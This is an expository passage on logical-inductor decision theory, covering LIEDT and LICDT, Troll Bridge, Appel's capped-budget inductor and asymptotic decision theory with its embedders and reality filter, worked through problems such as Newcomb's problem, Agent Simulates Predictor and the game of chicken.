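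Neither trader ever has to pay out on a bet about what happens when the agent sees a full box and takes both, because a perfect predictor ensures that this never happens outside a simulation. Exploration can't provide the evidence about every action that it was supposed to guarantee, because an agent that is going to explore by taking both boxes finds the large one already empty. The agent also becomes almost certain that it takes only the large box whenever it sees that box full, even if its program would nearly always take both.

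Demski thinks the missing evidence exists but the agent doesn't use it when deciding. The agent could run its own program on the observation "the large box is full" to find out what it would do. It could also notice that on days when its program would have taken both boxes, the large box was actually empty. Demski hasn't found an algorithm that combines these two sources of evidence into working counterfactuals.

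### Ratifiability and the law of logical causality

Demski explains the behaviour of LIEDT and LICDT by two principles. The first is ratifiability, which requires that a choice still look best to the agent once the agent knows it is making that choice. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced this requirement to make EDT agree with CDT in the cases where they had disagreed.

Some problems have no ratifiable action. In matching pennies against a skilled predictor, an agent that knows it is about to play heads would rather play tails, and vice versa. Demski therefore applies the ratifiability condition to the action probabilities. An agent that knows it is equally likely to play heads or tails has no reason to change those probabilities.

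Logical inductors meet this condition without being designed to, because they learn to predict how often the agent takes each action and estimate their own prices almost exactly. This is why LIEDT takes both boxes when the predictor knows only the agent's general tendency.

The second principle, which Demski calls the law of logical causality, covers predictors who know more than the agent. Under this law, an agent must treat an event as an effect of its action if learning about the event would change the probability it gives to that action. Suppose an agent takes one box on 99.5% of days and faces a perfect predictor. Learning that the opaque box is full would raise its probability of one-boxing from 99.5% to 100%. The full box therefore counts as an effect of the choice, although the predictor filled it earlier. The underlying illness in the medical case remains a cause, because an agent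 that already knows how likely it is to indulge the habit learns nothing more about its choice from the illness.

LICDT obeys this law because it learns by assuming that exploration makes its actions independent of everything that came before them. If something still varies with the action during exploration, LICDT treats it as an effect of the action. This is harmless in Newcomb's problem, where it leads the agent to get the million, but in XOR Blackmail it leads the agent to treat paying as a way of preventing disasters.

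### Fair problems and the unproved conjecture

To say exactly when the two agents should agree, Demski needed to exclude environments that respond to an agent's reasons. He calls a decision problem fair if it meets two conditions:

- Suppose P_n(A_n = a) tends to a limit for every action a, and a second agent's action probabilities tend to the same limits. Then E_n(U_n | A_n = a) tends to a limit for every action, and the limit is the same for both agents.
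- Restricting attention to exploration steps doesn't change these limits. E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n) tends to the same value as E_n(U_n | A_n = a).

A fair problem is continuous if small changes in the limiting action probabilities cause only small changes in the limiting payoffs. Demski didn't think these definitions were especially good. They use the inductor's own prices as the action probabilities, so whether a problem is fair can depend on the choice of inductor.

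Continuous fair problems have equilibria, which are sets of action probabilities that are a best response to the payoffs they produce. Since the second condition makes the two agents' estimates equal in the limit, the agents have the same equilibria, and if either agent converges, it converges to one of them. But they might converge to different ones. For example, suppose there are two actions, and each action's payoff is the probability the inductor gave it that day. An action that the agent usually takes has a payoff near 1, and one that it rarely takes has a payoff near 0, so the agent has reason to keep taking whichever action it usually takes. LIEDT with one inductor could converge to the first action and LICDT with another to the second. Either agent might also fail to converge.

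Demski's informal conditions for LIEDT and LICDT to agree are that the agent knows its own tendencies, that it obeys the law of logical causality, and that the environment treats exploratory and deliberate actions alike. The Troll Bridge problem violates the last condition because its environment reacts to exploration itself.

Demski's conjecture concerns a narrower class of problems, in which the payoff on day n depends only on the inductor's action probabilities and the action actually taken. His version of Newcomb's problem, with payoffs of 10p − 1 and 10p, is one example. He conjectured that, for continuous problems of this kind, if LICDT converges to an equilibrium with one inductor, then LIEDT converges to the same equilibrium with some inductor, and vice versa. The conjecture allows the two agents to behave differently when they share an inductor. Demski thought it was likely to be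 true and perhaps not hard to prove, but he didn't manage to prove it, and nobody appears to have proved or refuted it since.

*Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* proves a similar result for ordinary causal graphs without logical uncertainty. It assumes that the agent knows the probabilities with which it will choose, that those probabilities are the only direct cause of its action, and that every action has at least some small probability ε. Under these assumptions, CDT and EDT allow exactly the same choices. Because the agent already knows its own probabilities, its action gives it no further evidence about the action's causes, so cutting the links from those causes to the action, as CDT does, gives the same result as keeping them, as EDT does.

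That theorem doesn't settle the conjecture, because it isn't about logical inductors. Demski wrote in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that much formal work remained to connect the two, although the resemblance is close. As in the graphs, an inductor takes its observations as certain, knows its own beliefs, and supplies the only input to the agent's choice. By the time he wrote this, Demski no longer took agreement between CDT and EDT as a sign that both had found the correct counterfactuals. Transparent Newcomb had persuaded him that an agent sometimes needs to doubt its own observations, because it might be inside the predictor's simulation. Neither the graphs nor the inductors allow for that doubt.

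### Are these really evidential and causal decision theory?

Demski argues that an evidential agent that takes two boxes and a causal agent that pays the blackmailer are genuine versions of the two theories, though they look like botched implementations, and that the textbook verdicts depend on giving each theory a different problem. CDT gets a causal graph, while EDT gets a strong correlation between choice and prediction, with no explanation of how the agent could come to believe in that correlation. If the agent knows everything that the predictor observed, it may learn nothing new about the prediction from its own choice. Any remaining correlation comes from the agent and the predictor working out the same logical question, and the textbook cases don't explain how to reason about that.

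This defence works well for LIEDT. It conditions on each action and takes the best one, which is all EDT requires, and it two-boxes because it has unusually good self-knowledge. Philosophers already accept that EDT and CDT coincide for an agent with perfect self-knowledge, according to *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*. They still distinguish the theories because a theory of rationality should also apply to agents with less self-knowledge.

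LICDT has a weaker claim to its name. It fits Demski's later usage in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, where he counts any theory that uses counterfactuals as CDT, whether they rest on physical or logical causes. But most causal decision theorists care about what an action brings about. LICDT can test for that only statistically, and a blackmailer can defeat the test by choosing the days on which the agent gets to learn. Demski concedes much of this in a note he added to the theorem about causal graphs. He says that in XOR Blackmail there seems to be a perfectly good sense in which paying doesn't prevent the disaster, and that an agent that learns only by experimenting can't discover this. He adds that he doesn't know where that sense of causation comes from, or whether to trust it.

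## What happens when the environment reacts to exploration itself?

Troll Bridge is a decision problem about an agent that wants to cross a bridge over a river. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", meaning any reason except that crossing looks like the best choice. Exploration is a dumb reason. So is a contradiction in the agent's own logic, since an inconsistent system can prove that anything is a good idea. The problem isn't fair by Demski's definition, because the troll reacts to why the agent crosses. It still interests researchers because some agents seem to become certain that the bridge will explode if they cross, even though they could cross safely.

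Demski's post *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Eisenstat, who had already published the problem in abstract form, without the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Garrabrant had conjectured that the lengths of proofs could help identify genuine counterfactuals. In Eisenstat's example, an action provably implies an outcome that, intuitively, wouldn't happen if the agent took the action. Eisenstat argued for trusting the intuition.

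### The proof-based version

In the first version, the troll destroys the bridge if Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. Crossing pays 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't, and staying pays 0. The agent looks for proofs in PA of what each action pays, and takes the action with the highest provable payoff. Staying provably pays 0, so the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing pays at least 0.

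Appel points out in *Musings on Exploration* that this agent behaves as if it had a chicken rule, although it has no explicit one. If PA proved that the agent doesn't cross, PA would also prove "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", and the agent would find that proof and cross.

Let φ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". The argument against crossing goes as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves φ.
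2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its source code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or 0.
4. The payoff can't have two values, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. But a proof that it doesn't cross makes the agent cross. PA can check this from the source code, so PA also proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
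7. So if PA proves φ, then φ is true. Steps 1 to 6 use only the source code and ordinary logic, so PA can prove this too.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

If PA is consistent, it can't also prove a better payoff for crossing, because steps 4 and 5 would then produce a contradiction. The agent finds proofs that crossing yields −10 and staying yields 0, so it stays.

The post originally made the first two suppositions in the opposite order, and a reader objected that Löb's theorem doesn't generally hold inside an additional assumption. Later versions avoid this by starting with the proof of φ. Another reader filled in the details of step 5 that the post had skipped. With those repairs, the proof of the proof-based result is complete.

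The chicken rule protected the agent in the 5-and-10 problem because a spurious proof would have contradicted a genuine one. Here φ has no genuine proof to contradict, because proving that crossing yields 10 would require PA to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't do that if it is consistent.

A reader called Stuart noticed that the proof fails if the agent crosses by default, meaning whenever its search finds nothing useful. Demski replied that the troll could then treat crossing by default as a dumb reason and blow up the bridge, though he hadn't checked that variant in detail. He also worried that an agent's good sense might depend on something as arbitrary as its default action.

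Staying is reasonable for this agent, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects that the agent also proves the bridge would explode if it crossed, when one would expect it to be unsure what would happen. It reasons as if walking across a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

### An agent that can take risks

Demski shows that a similar argument stops an agent that uses probabilities from crossing, even though such an agent should be able to cross as a calculated risk. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, its expected payoff from crossing would be 9.8, against 0 for staying.

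Suppose the agent is certain of everything PA proves. It crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the two are tied. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10, and the agent crosses. It can't have expected more from crossing than from staying, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and crossing does pay −10. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and stays.

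However small the loss from the explosion, even a millionth of a unit, the agent would still give up 10 to avoid it, because it regards the explosion as certain. Demski considers this an outright mistake, whereas the proof-based agent's choice was at least defensible. The argument as stated applies to an agent that knows every theorem at once. Demski claims that it also works for an agent that only accepts the proofs it finds, provided it eventually finds this one.

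Demski compares Troll Bridge to the medical cases that philosophers use against evidential decision theory. In both, the agent avoids a harmless action because it would be a sign of something bad. The underlying cause in Troll Bridge is an inconsistency, which would produce both the crossing and the explosion. The tickle defence relies on a person noticing their own urge to act, but a consistent system can't verify its own consistency. Demski has often defended evidential decision theory against such cases, but he admits that his defences don't work here.

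### A troll that punishes exploration

For agents built on logical inductors, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as an exploration step:

U_n = 1 if the agent crosses deliberately,

U_n = 0 if it crosses as exploration,

U_n = 0.5 if it stays.

These payoffs cause trouble even without a Löbian argument. They match those of the ten-dollar bill that paid only when the agent chose it deliberately, so LICDT stays and LIEDT keeps to whichever action it prefers at the start. With ε = 0.01, LIEDT averages 0.9925 a day if it starts by crossing and 0.4975 if it starts by staying.

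In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel argues that this difficulty isn't a fair objection to exploration steps, because some version of the troll can defeat almost any way of exploring. Some learning algorithms start with inflated estimates for untried actions, and others add a bonus for the information an action would provide. A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the information bonus for crossing exceeded some threshold. People might fail too, if the troll struck whenever someone thought, "I feel like doing something unusual." Randomised experiments are one of the best ways to learn what causes what, so nobody should expect an agent to do well in an environment that punishes experimenting.

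Appel first thought that Thompson sampling might be an exception. This method picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It has no separate exploration step for the troll to detect. But a reader pointed out that it still randomises, and Appel agreed that a troll could strike whenever the agent crossed even though crossing wasn't its highest-ranked action.

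Demski also considers the ordinary difficulty uninteresting. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he sets two conditions for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The agent must fail whatever its initial beliefs, and there must still be a sense in which it could get across if it tried. The first condition doesn't hold for an agent that learns purely from rewards, because such an agent crosses if it starts out optimistic enough. If the troll instead destroyed the bridge unless the agent already had a record of safe crossings, no agent could ever build up such a record. The first condition would then hold but the second would not, because the bridge would always explode and avoiding it would be reasonable.

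### Does logic forbid a logical inductor from crossing?

Demski makes a much stronger claim about logical inductors. An agent might cross the bridge safely for a long time, earning the full payoff and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, then one day find the Löbian proof and stop crossing except when exploring. *Troll Bridge* asserts this but omits the proof. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* contains an earlier sketch, which Demski said he hadn't checked in detail.

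For LIEDT, the sketch comes to this. Let φ_n be "if the agent crosses on day n, its payoff is 0".

1. Suppose that the deductive process has a proof of φ_n by day n.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses on day n.
3. If n is large enough, the inductor's prices already reflect the proof. Its expected payoff from crossing is then close to 0, which is less than the 0.5 from staying.
4. So the agent can only be crossing because it is exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is 0.
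5. A proof of φ_n by day n would therefore make φ_n true. The system can prove this for every large enough n, and a version of Löb's theorem yields a proof of φ_n.

The ordinary form of Löb's theorem isn't quite enough for this, because the proof has to be found by day n. A reader doubted that the theorem could apply to a search that finds only finitely many proofs. Demski answered that Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, had worked out a version for bounded searches, but that it needs further assumptions because a limited search might not find the right proof.

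Step 3 is also open to doubt. Provability induction guarantees that prices reflect theorems in the long run, but the argument needs the price to respond by a particular day, no matter which traders bet against it. Paul Christiano didn't believe the argument when Demski first gave it, and suggested considering a trader with 90% of the initial wealth that trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that such a trader would lose its wealth at once in an inductor whose prices jump to 1 when a proof appears. He would be surprised if slower inductors behaved very differently, but he could see how the delay might block the proof.

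### What the standard algorithm does with a proof

In 2018 Appel examined what happens to such a trader under the algorithm from *Logical Induction* and found an unexpected loophole in the algorithm's budgets. The algorithm scales down a trader's order if, in some plausible world, the order would lose more than the trader has left. But once a sentence has been proved, it is true in every plausible world, so buying it can't lose money and the budget doesn't limit the order.

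A trader with almost no money can therefore wait for a proof, write down the largest number it can, and buy that many shares of the proved sentence. That number grows extremely fast from day to day, so the trader's order soon dwarfs everyone else's. This forces the sentence's price towards 1, even if a rich trader bets against it. Step 3 of the sketch then seems to hold. Although neither result is a finished theorem, Appel concluded that the standard algorithm appears to allow agents to end up refusing to cross, and that an inductor whose prices jump to 1 on proof probably does too.

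The loophole also undermines Garrabrant's argument that an agent without exploration can settle on the five-dollar bill. Once the short proof of "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" appears, a small trader can buy enough shares of that sentence to overwhelm the rich trader who was keeping the expected payoff of taking the ten low, and the agent takes the ten. Eisenstat's fix for the same example assumed that prices respect proofs in this way, and Appel found that the standard algorithm's prices nearly do.

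But if a proof of "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 0" arrived first, small traders could force up the price of that sentence instead, and the agent would take the five. This is the same self-fulfilling loop that occurs with the proof-based agent. Appel strongly suspects that a suitable ordering of the proofs could make any given inductor settle on either bill, but hasn't proved it.

### Capped budgets and a trader that favours crossing

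Appel's remedy limits the number of shares that a trader can buy or sell, even when it can't lose money on them. If a trader with a budget of $5 is already down $3 in some plausible world, it can trade at most two shares that day. If it orders four shares of a sentence that already has a proof, it gets only two, whereas the standard algorithm would let it buy any number.

The result is technically not a logical inductor, because an efficient trader could exploit it. Its prices can lag slightly behind the proofs, so the trader could place rapidly growing bets on sentences the deductive process has already settled. Appel claims that every theorem Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors still holds. The traders in their proofs never place orders much larger than their own worst-case wealth, so the cap barely affects them. Appel outlines how to adapt the proofs but doesn't write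 them all out.

To this modified inductor, Appel adds an enforcing trader with a large starting budget. It begins trading only after the inductor's estimate for staying has come permanently within 0.005 of 0.5. From then on, it works like this:

1. The expected payoff of crossing is an average of the prices of contracts such as "the payoff is above 0.3, given that the agent crosses". The enforcing trader buys any of these contracts that cost less than 51 cents.
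2. The lower the price falls, the more it buys. By the time a contract is down to 50.5 cents, the trader is ready to spend its entire budget.
3. As long as it doesn't run out of money, all these prices stay above 50.5 cents. The expected payoff of crossing is then above 0.505 and that of staying is below it.
4. The agent therefore crosses on every day that isn't an exploration step.

Unlike the rich trader who kept the ten's price near 0, this trader makes bets that settle, and it usually wins them. When it buys a contract for 51 cents, it gains 49 cents if the agent crosses deliberately and loses 51 cents if the agent crosses as exploration. With ε = 0.01, deliberate crossings are 198 times as common as exploratory ones, so the trader gains about 48 cents per contract on average.

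An early run of exploratory crossings could still ruin the enforcing trader, since each explosion makes it poorer and the traders on the other side richer. Appel shows that the cap initially limits all the other traders together to about seven shares a day. The enforcing trader can start with far more money than that, so its opponents would need a long winning streak against heavy odds to ruin it.

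Appel doesn't prove that such a streak is sufficiently unlikely. The "gambler's ruin" results show that a gambler who keeps playing a losing game eventually goes broke. The argument needs a slightly different result, that a gambler in a losing game against a much richer opponent will almost certainly never catch up. Appel is extremely confident of this but assumes it. The argument also treats the exploration steps as truly random and assumes that the deductive process doesn't report safe crossings more slowly than explosions. If it reported the explosions first and most of the safe crossings much later, the enforcing trader could run out of money while waiting.

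If these assumptions hold, the Löbian argument fails at step 3. The system can no longer show that a proof of φ_n would convince the agent, because the enforcing trader could keep the price of crossing high despite the proof. Without that step, there is no reason for the proof to exist, and the agent continues to cross.

That would refute the claim that logic prevents every such agent from crossing, but it wouldn't give the agent a way to learn that crossing is a good idea, because someone has to put the enforcing trader there in advance. An equally rich trader that favoured staying would face no such test. It could keep the estimate for crossing low, so the agent would cross only when exploring, and those crossings fail. LIEDT therefore still has the usual problem that the outcome depends on its initial beliefs. This doesn't help LICDT either, because LICDT looks only at exploratory crossings.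 Appel considers the construction an ugly hack and expects a proper solution to do without exploration steps.

Demski's more basic objection, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, is that the agent gets across only because its prices are slightly slow to reflect proofs. Removing that delay would be right by every principle of good reasoning, since traders could make free money from it, but would make the agent's decisions much worse. He finds it unprincipled to make an exception for one awkward problem, though he would be interested in an independent reason for a looser connection between proofs and prices. He prefers solutions in which the agent becomes certain of whatever it proves, for instance by keeping its counterfactual beliefs separate from its conditional ones.

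The loosening may be less arbitrary than it sounds. A comment under *Musings on Exploration* credits Eisenstat with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold if one replaces "φ is provable" with "φ has a probability of at least 95%". An agent that acts on high confidence therefore needn't have all the problems of one that acts on proof. Nobody in that discussion turned this into a solution to Troll Bridge.

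### Is it irrational to refuse?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought that the proof-based agent was right, and one reader's account of its reasoning makes refusing to cross sound like sensible caution. In this account, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would explode, and the agent should not cross.

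Demski replied with an example from chess, in which a player can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she leaves the queen where it is. Demski thinks she should work out what the move leads to before drawing any conclusion about her own competence.

The reader who had asked for the example objected that a player whose skill varies from day to day should be careful about moves that look especially attractive to her on her bad days. Demski conceded this. She may predict later mistakes from a move that already looks foolish for some other reason. The reasoning goes wrong only if the move looks foolish because she expects later mistakes, and she expects those mistakes only because the move looks foolish.

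He also conceded that the proof-based agent might be sensible by this distinction. It has an independent reason not to cross, because it can never prove that the bridge is safe. The agent that weighs probabilities starts with no particular reason to think that crossing is foolish, yet it still becomes certain that crossing would end in disaster.

Another reader suggested that the agent's conclusion is correct but answers the wrong question. Someone who knew the agent's source code and saw it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic, PA, was inconsistent and expect an explosion. But an agent deciding what to do needs to know what crossing would cause, and crossing doesn't cause PA to be inconsistent. Demski agreed, but some defenders of proof-based decision theory maintain that the agent can control whether PA is consistent, in the only sense of control that matters to it. Demski thinks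 the dispute about the proof-based version depends almost entirely on whether it is reasonable for the agent to believe it has this control.

Another suggestion was that the agent could stop thinking before it found the troublesome proof. Demski answered that there may be no good time to stop, because the proof is short and an agent's early beliefs are unreliable. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he had similarly argued that if the agent chooses its policy at an earlier stage of the inductor, and that stage also gets later as n grows, the stage eventually includes the proof.

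Demski is more inclined to say that Troll Bridge is too hard than that the agent's reasoning is sound. He doubts such cases are common and uses them to test theories of counterfactuals. All his versions for agents that reason logically depend on some form of the chicken rule. Removing the rule would bring back the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent, and he thinks those proofs are a much more common problem.

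## Can an optimistic choice among models replace exploration?

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is a proposal for learning about untaken actions without forced exploration. The agent has a finite list of models of its situation, each of which predicts a payoff for every strategy the agent could follow. It sets aside the models that mispredict the payoff it actually receives, then follows the strategy with the highest payoff predicted by any remaining model. If that prediction is wrong, the agent finds out by following the strategy.

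On 15 October 2016, a user called gallabytes posted a link on the LessWrong forum to the original paper on asymptotic decision theory, according to GreaterWrong's archive of the forum (2016). LIEDT with exploration was already several months old. Alex Appel published a revised version, *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, in 2018, partly to answer an argument that had led researchers to shelve asymptotic decision theory.

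### Embedders and the reality filter

ADT's models are embedders, which are programs that take the action a strategy chooses and return the payoff for that action. For an embedder F, F_n(s) is the payoff of strategy s on day n. An embedder may use random numbers, as long as another program can approximate the probability of each result. In Newcomb's problem, one embedder might substitute the strategy's action for both the agent's action and the predictor's forecast, while another might replace only the agent's action.

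The agent also needs a finite list of strategies, such as "always take the ten", and a sequence of tolerances δ_n that shrinks to 0. For each embedder F, let opt(F) be the agent that each day follows the strategy with the highest E_n(F_n(s)). On day n, ADT does the following:

1. It checks whether each embedder, with ADT itself in the agent's place, gives the payoff that ADT really expects: R_n(F) = max(0, 1 − |E_n(F_n(ADT)) − E_n(U_n)| / δ_n).
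2. It multiplies the result by the payoff that the embedder promises: score = R_n(F) · E_n(F_n(opt(F))).
3. It finds the embedder with the highest score and does what opt(F) does.

Step 1 is the reality filter. Its value is 1 for an embedder that matches the real expectation exactly and falls steadily to 0 as the gap between the two grows to δ_n.

Appel requires "fast feedback", meaning that the deductive process reports each day's payoff by the next day. A narrow interval around the payoff is enough, since the exact number might have endless digits. Appel then proves that if the real payoffs come from running some embedder on ADT with random bits, the two expectations in step 1 converge for that embedder. If they differed by a fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one, spreading the bets over many days so that luck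 averages out.

### Testing false promises

Suppose the agent chooses between the two bills every day, with the five worth 0.25 and the ten worth 0.5. It has three embedders:

| Embedder | Payoff for the five | Payoff for the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gloomy | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rosy | 1 | 0.5 |

The gloomy embedder contains the false belief that taking the ten pays 0, which trapped the agent without exploration. If ADT always took the five, the accurate and gloomy embedders would both pass the filter, since they are right about the five. But the best payoff is 0.5 under the accurate embedder and only 0.25 under the gloomy one, so ADT acts on the accurate one and takes the ten. The gloomy embedder then gives a payoff of 0 when the real payoff is 0.5, so it fails the filter.

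The rosy embedder predicts a higher payoff than either, so ADT may start by taking the five. It then gets 0.25, where the embedder predicted 1. Once the inductor learns this, the filter lowers the rosy embedder's score and ADT switches to taking the ten.

The rosy embedder doesn't disappear completely, because its estimate for the ten is correct. Let q be the inductor's probability that ADT will take the five. The gap in step 1 is then 0.75q, so the rosy embedder's score is 1 − 0.75q/δ_n, which is higher than the accurate embedder's 0.5 whenever q is below two-thirds of δ_n. ADT therefore takes the five when it is sure enough that it won't, as it would under the chicken rule. With δ_n = 0.03, it takes the five on about 2% of days, a share that goes to zero as δ_n shrinks.

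ADT tests the five because a model predicts a very high payoff for it, whereas an exploring agent tries every action regardless of what its models predict. If every embedder on the list predicts that pressing the self-destruct button is fatal, ADT never presses it. But a single embedder that predicts a high enough payoff for pressing the button would lead ADT to press it and be destroyed.

ADT turns claims about untaken actions into calculations. This avoids the first obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, which is that nobody can observe those actions. Unlike the rich trader's conditional contracts, bets on these claims don't lapse. Whatever the agent does, the deductive process can calculate, or at least estimate by repeated runs, the payoff that an embedder gives to "always take the ten". A trader who keeps the market's estimate of that payoff too low therefore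 loses money.

### How the 2016 version differed

Demski describes the original theory as two algorithms. The first picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff in a single given embedder. The second learns which embedder to use, by the same optimistic rule.

In the original version, agents chose probabilities for their moves. Appel disliked this because it assumes an agent can randomise perfectly. In the revised version, an agent randomises by taking an action that consults a random-number generator in the environment, which may be correlated with other parts of the environment. The original also used a smooth substitute for "take the highest", which mixed between strategies with nearly equal payoffs. The paper then examined the agent's behaviour as its accuracy parameter goes to 0.

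Good behaviour depended on three strict conditions: every strategy on the list had to settle on fixed probabilities, every embedder had to give a settled payoff to a settled strategy, and small changes in behaviour could cause only small changes in payoff. Appel notes that these conditions exclude most games, including predicting a sequence of bits. A comment under *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* similarly describes the results as limited to problems where the best strategy is to make the same move each time. The post itself classes the original theory as an ε-exploration approach, whereas Appel's version has no exploration step.

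### Agent Simulates Predictor

ADT's main success is on Agent Simulates Predictor, where LIDT ends up with $1,000 a round instead of $1,000,000. In Appel's version, the agent gets $1,000,000 times the predictor's probability that it takes one box, plus $1,000 if it takes both.

Suppose the list includes a linked embedder, in which changing the strategy also changes the forecast. In this embedder, "always take one box" gets $1,000,000, because the predictor expects it, and "always take both" gets $1,000. The agent can calculate and compare these payoffs without having to surprise the predictor to see what happens. If ADT learns to use the linked embedder, it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

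ADT may not learn to use it all the time. Suppose the list also includes a fixed-forecast embedder, which changes only the action and keeps the predictor's real probability, p. This embedder also passes the filter, because putting ADT in the agent's place changes nothing. It predicts 1,000 + 1,000,000p dollars for taking both boxes, which is more than $1,000,000 when p is above 99.9%. So ADT takes both boxes when p is above 99.9% and one box when it is below, and p settles at about 99.9%. The agent gets about $999,000 a round, so the rival embedder costs it roughly $1,000, far less than LIDT's loss.

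Appel is about 90% sure that ADT also does well in XOR Blackmail and in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay afterwards. ADT doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging, a problem that requires an updateless choice.

Demski wondered whether ADT solves Agent Simulates Predictor only because it unrealistically assumes that it can get any other strategy's payoff by copying that strategy. On any particular day, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. A more realistic agent would notice this, reason like LIDT and end up poorer.

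### Two ADT agents in a game of chicken

The same assumption looks much worse in the game of chicken. Let a driver get 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 0.8 for swerving, and 0 for a crash. Demski considers an ADT agent playing against another ADT agent, with three embedders:

| Embedder | The other driver | Best strategy according to the embedder |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | uses the same strategy | swerve |
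| Spoofer | is an ADT agent that knows which strategy it faces | go straight |
| Delusion | is an ADT agent that thinks it faces ADT, whatever it really faces | do the opposite of what ADT usually does |

Demski argued that all three models pass the reality filter, because each describes the real game when ADT is the strategy. The spoofer model predicts the highest payoff, because in it the other driver learns that "always go straight" never swerves, and so gets out of the way. Both agents choose this model, so each goes straight as if it moved first and the other had to adapt, and they crash.

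Demski mostly blamed the filter. It tests an embedder with ADT in the agent's place, when it should test the policy that ADT ends up choosing. The spoofer gives "always go straight" a payoff of 1, but an agent that goes straight in the real game gets 0, so a filter that tested the policy would reject the spoofer. Demski suspected that this change might turn ADT into something like LIDT.

Appel's rebuttal is that the existing filter already rejects the spoofer:

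1. Suppose an ADT agent with all three embedders settles on going straight. Its opponent does the same, so they crash and get 0.
2. The driver inside the spoofer has only one embedder, in which it faces someone who always goes straight. That driver learns to swerve. The spoofer therefore gives ADT a payoff of 1.
3. The real payoff is 0, so the spoofer fails the filter.
4. The copy and delusion embedders both recommend swerving against a driver who goes straight. The agent swerves, which contradicts step 1.

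Appel traces the mistake to using one name for two agents, an ADT agent with a single embedder and one with three. The rebuttal shows that the agent can't settle on going straight, but it doesn't prove that the agent settles on swerving. When the agent swerves, the spoofer gives the right payoff again and passes the filter, just as the rosy embedder did. The agent will probably return to the spoofer on a small and shrinking share of days.

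In the comments, a reader offered a different spoofer that seemed to survive. In it, the other driver reads the agent's program and swerves if that program is NeverSwerveBot, which always goes straight, but goes straight if the program is ADT. When ADT always goes straight, this embedder correctly predicts a crash, so it passes the filter. It also assigns NeverSwerveBot a payoff of 1, so ADT copies NeverSwerveBot and never swerves.

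Appel objected that NeverSwerveBot and ADT would then take the same action, and an inductor that had learned this would assign both the same expected payoff. The reader answered that this holds only if embedders respond to actions. An embedder that responds to programs can treat the two differently even though both always go straight.

Appel then recalled that the original paper had a continuity condition requiring an embedder to give nearly the same payoff to agents that behave nearly the same. The reader agreed that this rules out the new spoofer, so whether ADT crashes depends on whether its list may include discontinuous embedders. In the revised version, embedders receive only actions, so each one gives NeverSwerveBot the same payoff as an ADT agent that always goes straight.

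### Crashing one day in ten

ADT can crash even without a spoofer. Appel considers a list with only the copy and delusion embedders, and adds a strategy that swerves at random with probability 0.9. In the copy embedder, both drivers follow this strategy independently. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.8 for swerving plus 0.1 × 0.9 for going straight while the other driver swerves, which totals 0.81, slightly better than the 0.8 from always swerving.

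If both agents always used the copy embedder, they would each swerve 90% of the time. The delusion embedder would then assign going straight a value of 0.9, because it holds the other driver's behaviour fixed. This is higher than the copy embedder's 0.81, so ADT would switch to the delusion embedder. But if both agents always used the delusion embedder, they would go straight more often until each swerved only 80% of the time, at which point going straight would be worth no more than swerving. The copy embedder's 0.81 would then be higher than the delusion embedder's value, so ADT would switch back.

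The agent settles into using the copy embedder on about 90% of days and the delusion embedder on the other 10%, but it can't predict which it will use on a given day. It swerves on 81% of days, so the delusion embedder predicts a payoff of 0.81 for going straight, matching the payoff the copy embedder predicts. But the two agents are identical, so they use the delusion embedder on the same days and crash. Each gets 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 on average, less than the 0.81 that both embedders predict. Appel was moderately sure that no other stable outcome exists.

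The prisoner's dilemma leads to a similar problem. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* criticises the original theory for not learning the right counterfactuals when it plays against a copy of itself. With the payoffs used earlier, the copy embedder predicts $9 for cooperating, the value of mutual cooperation to each player. The delusion embedder predicts that defecting earns $10 times the other player's probability of cooperating. The two predictions are equal when the players cooperate 90% of the time. Both defect on the other days, so they average $8.10. LIEDT and LICDT do better because they learn to cooperate with exact copies.

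### When the list of models is infinite

A finite list is a serious limitation, since no short list is likely to contain a correct model of a complicated world. Appel shows that optimism fails badly if the list is infinite. Imagine a button that always gives an electric shock, and an infinite list of models:

- Pressing the button gives a reward every time.
- Pressing it gives a shock the first time and a reward every time after that.
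- Pressing it gives a shock the first two times and a reward after that, and so on for every whole number.
- Pressing it always gives a shock.

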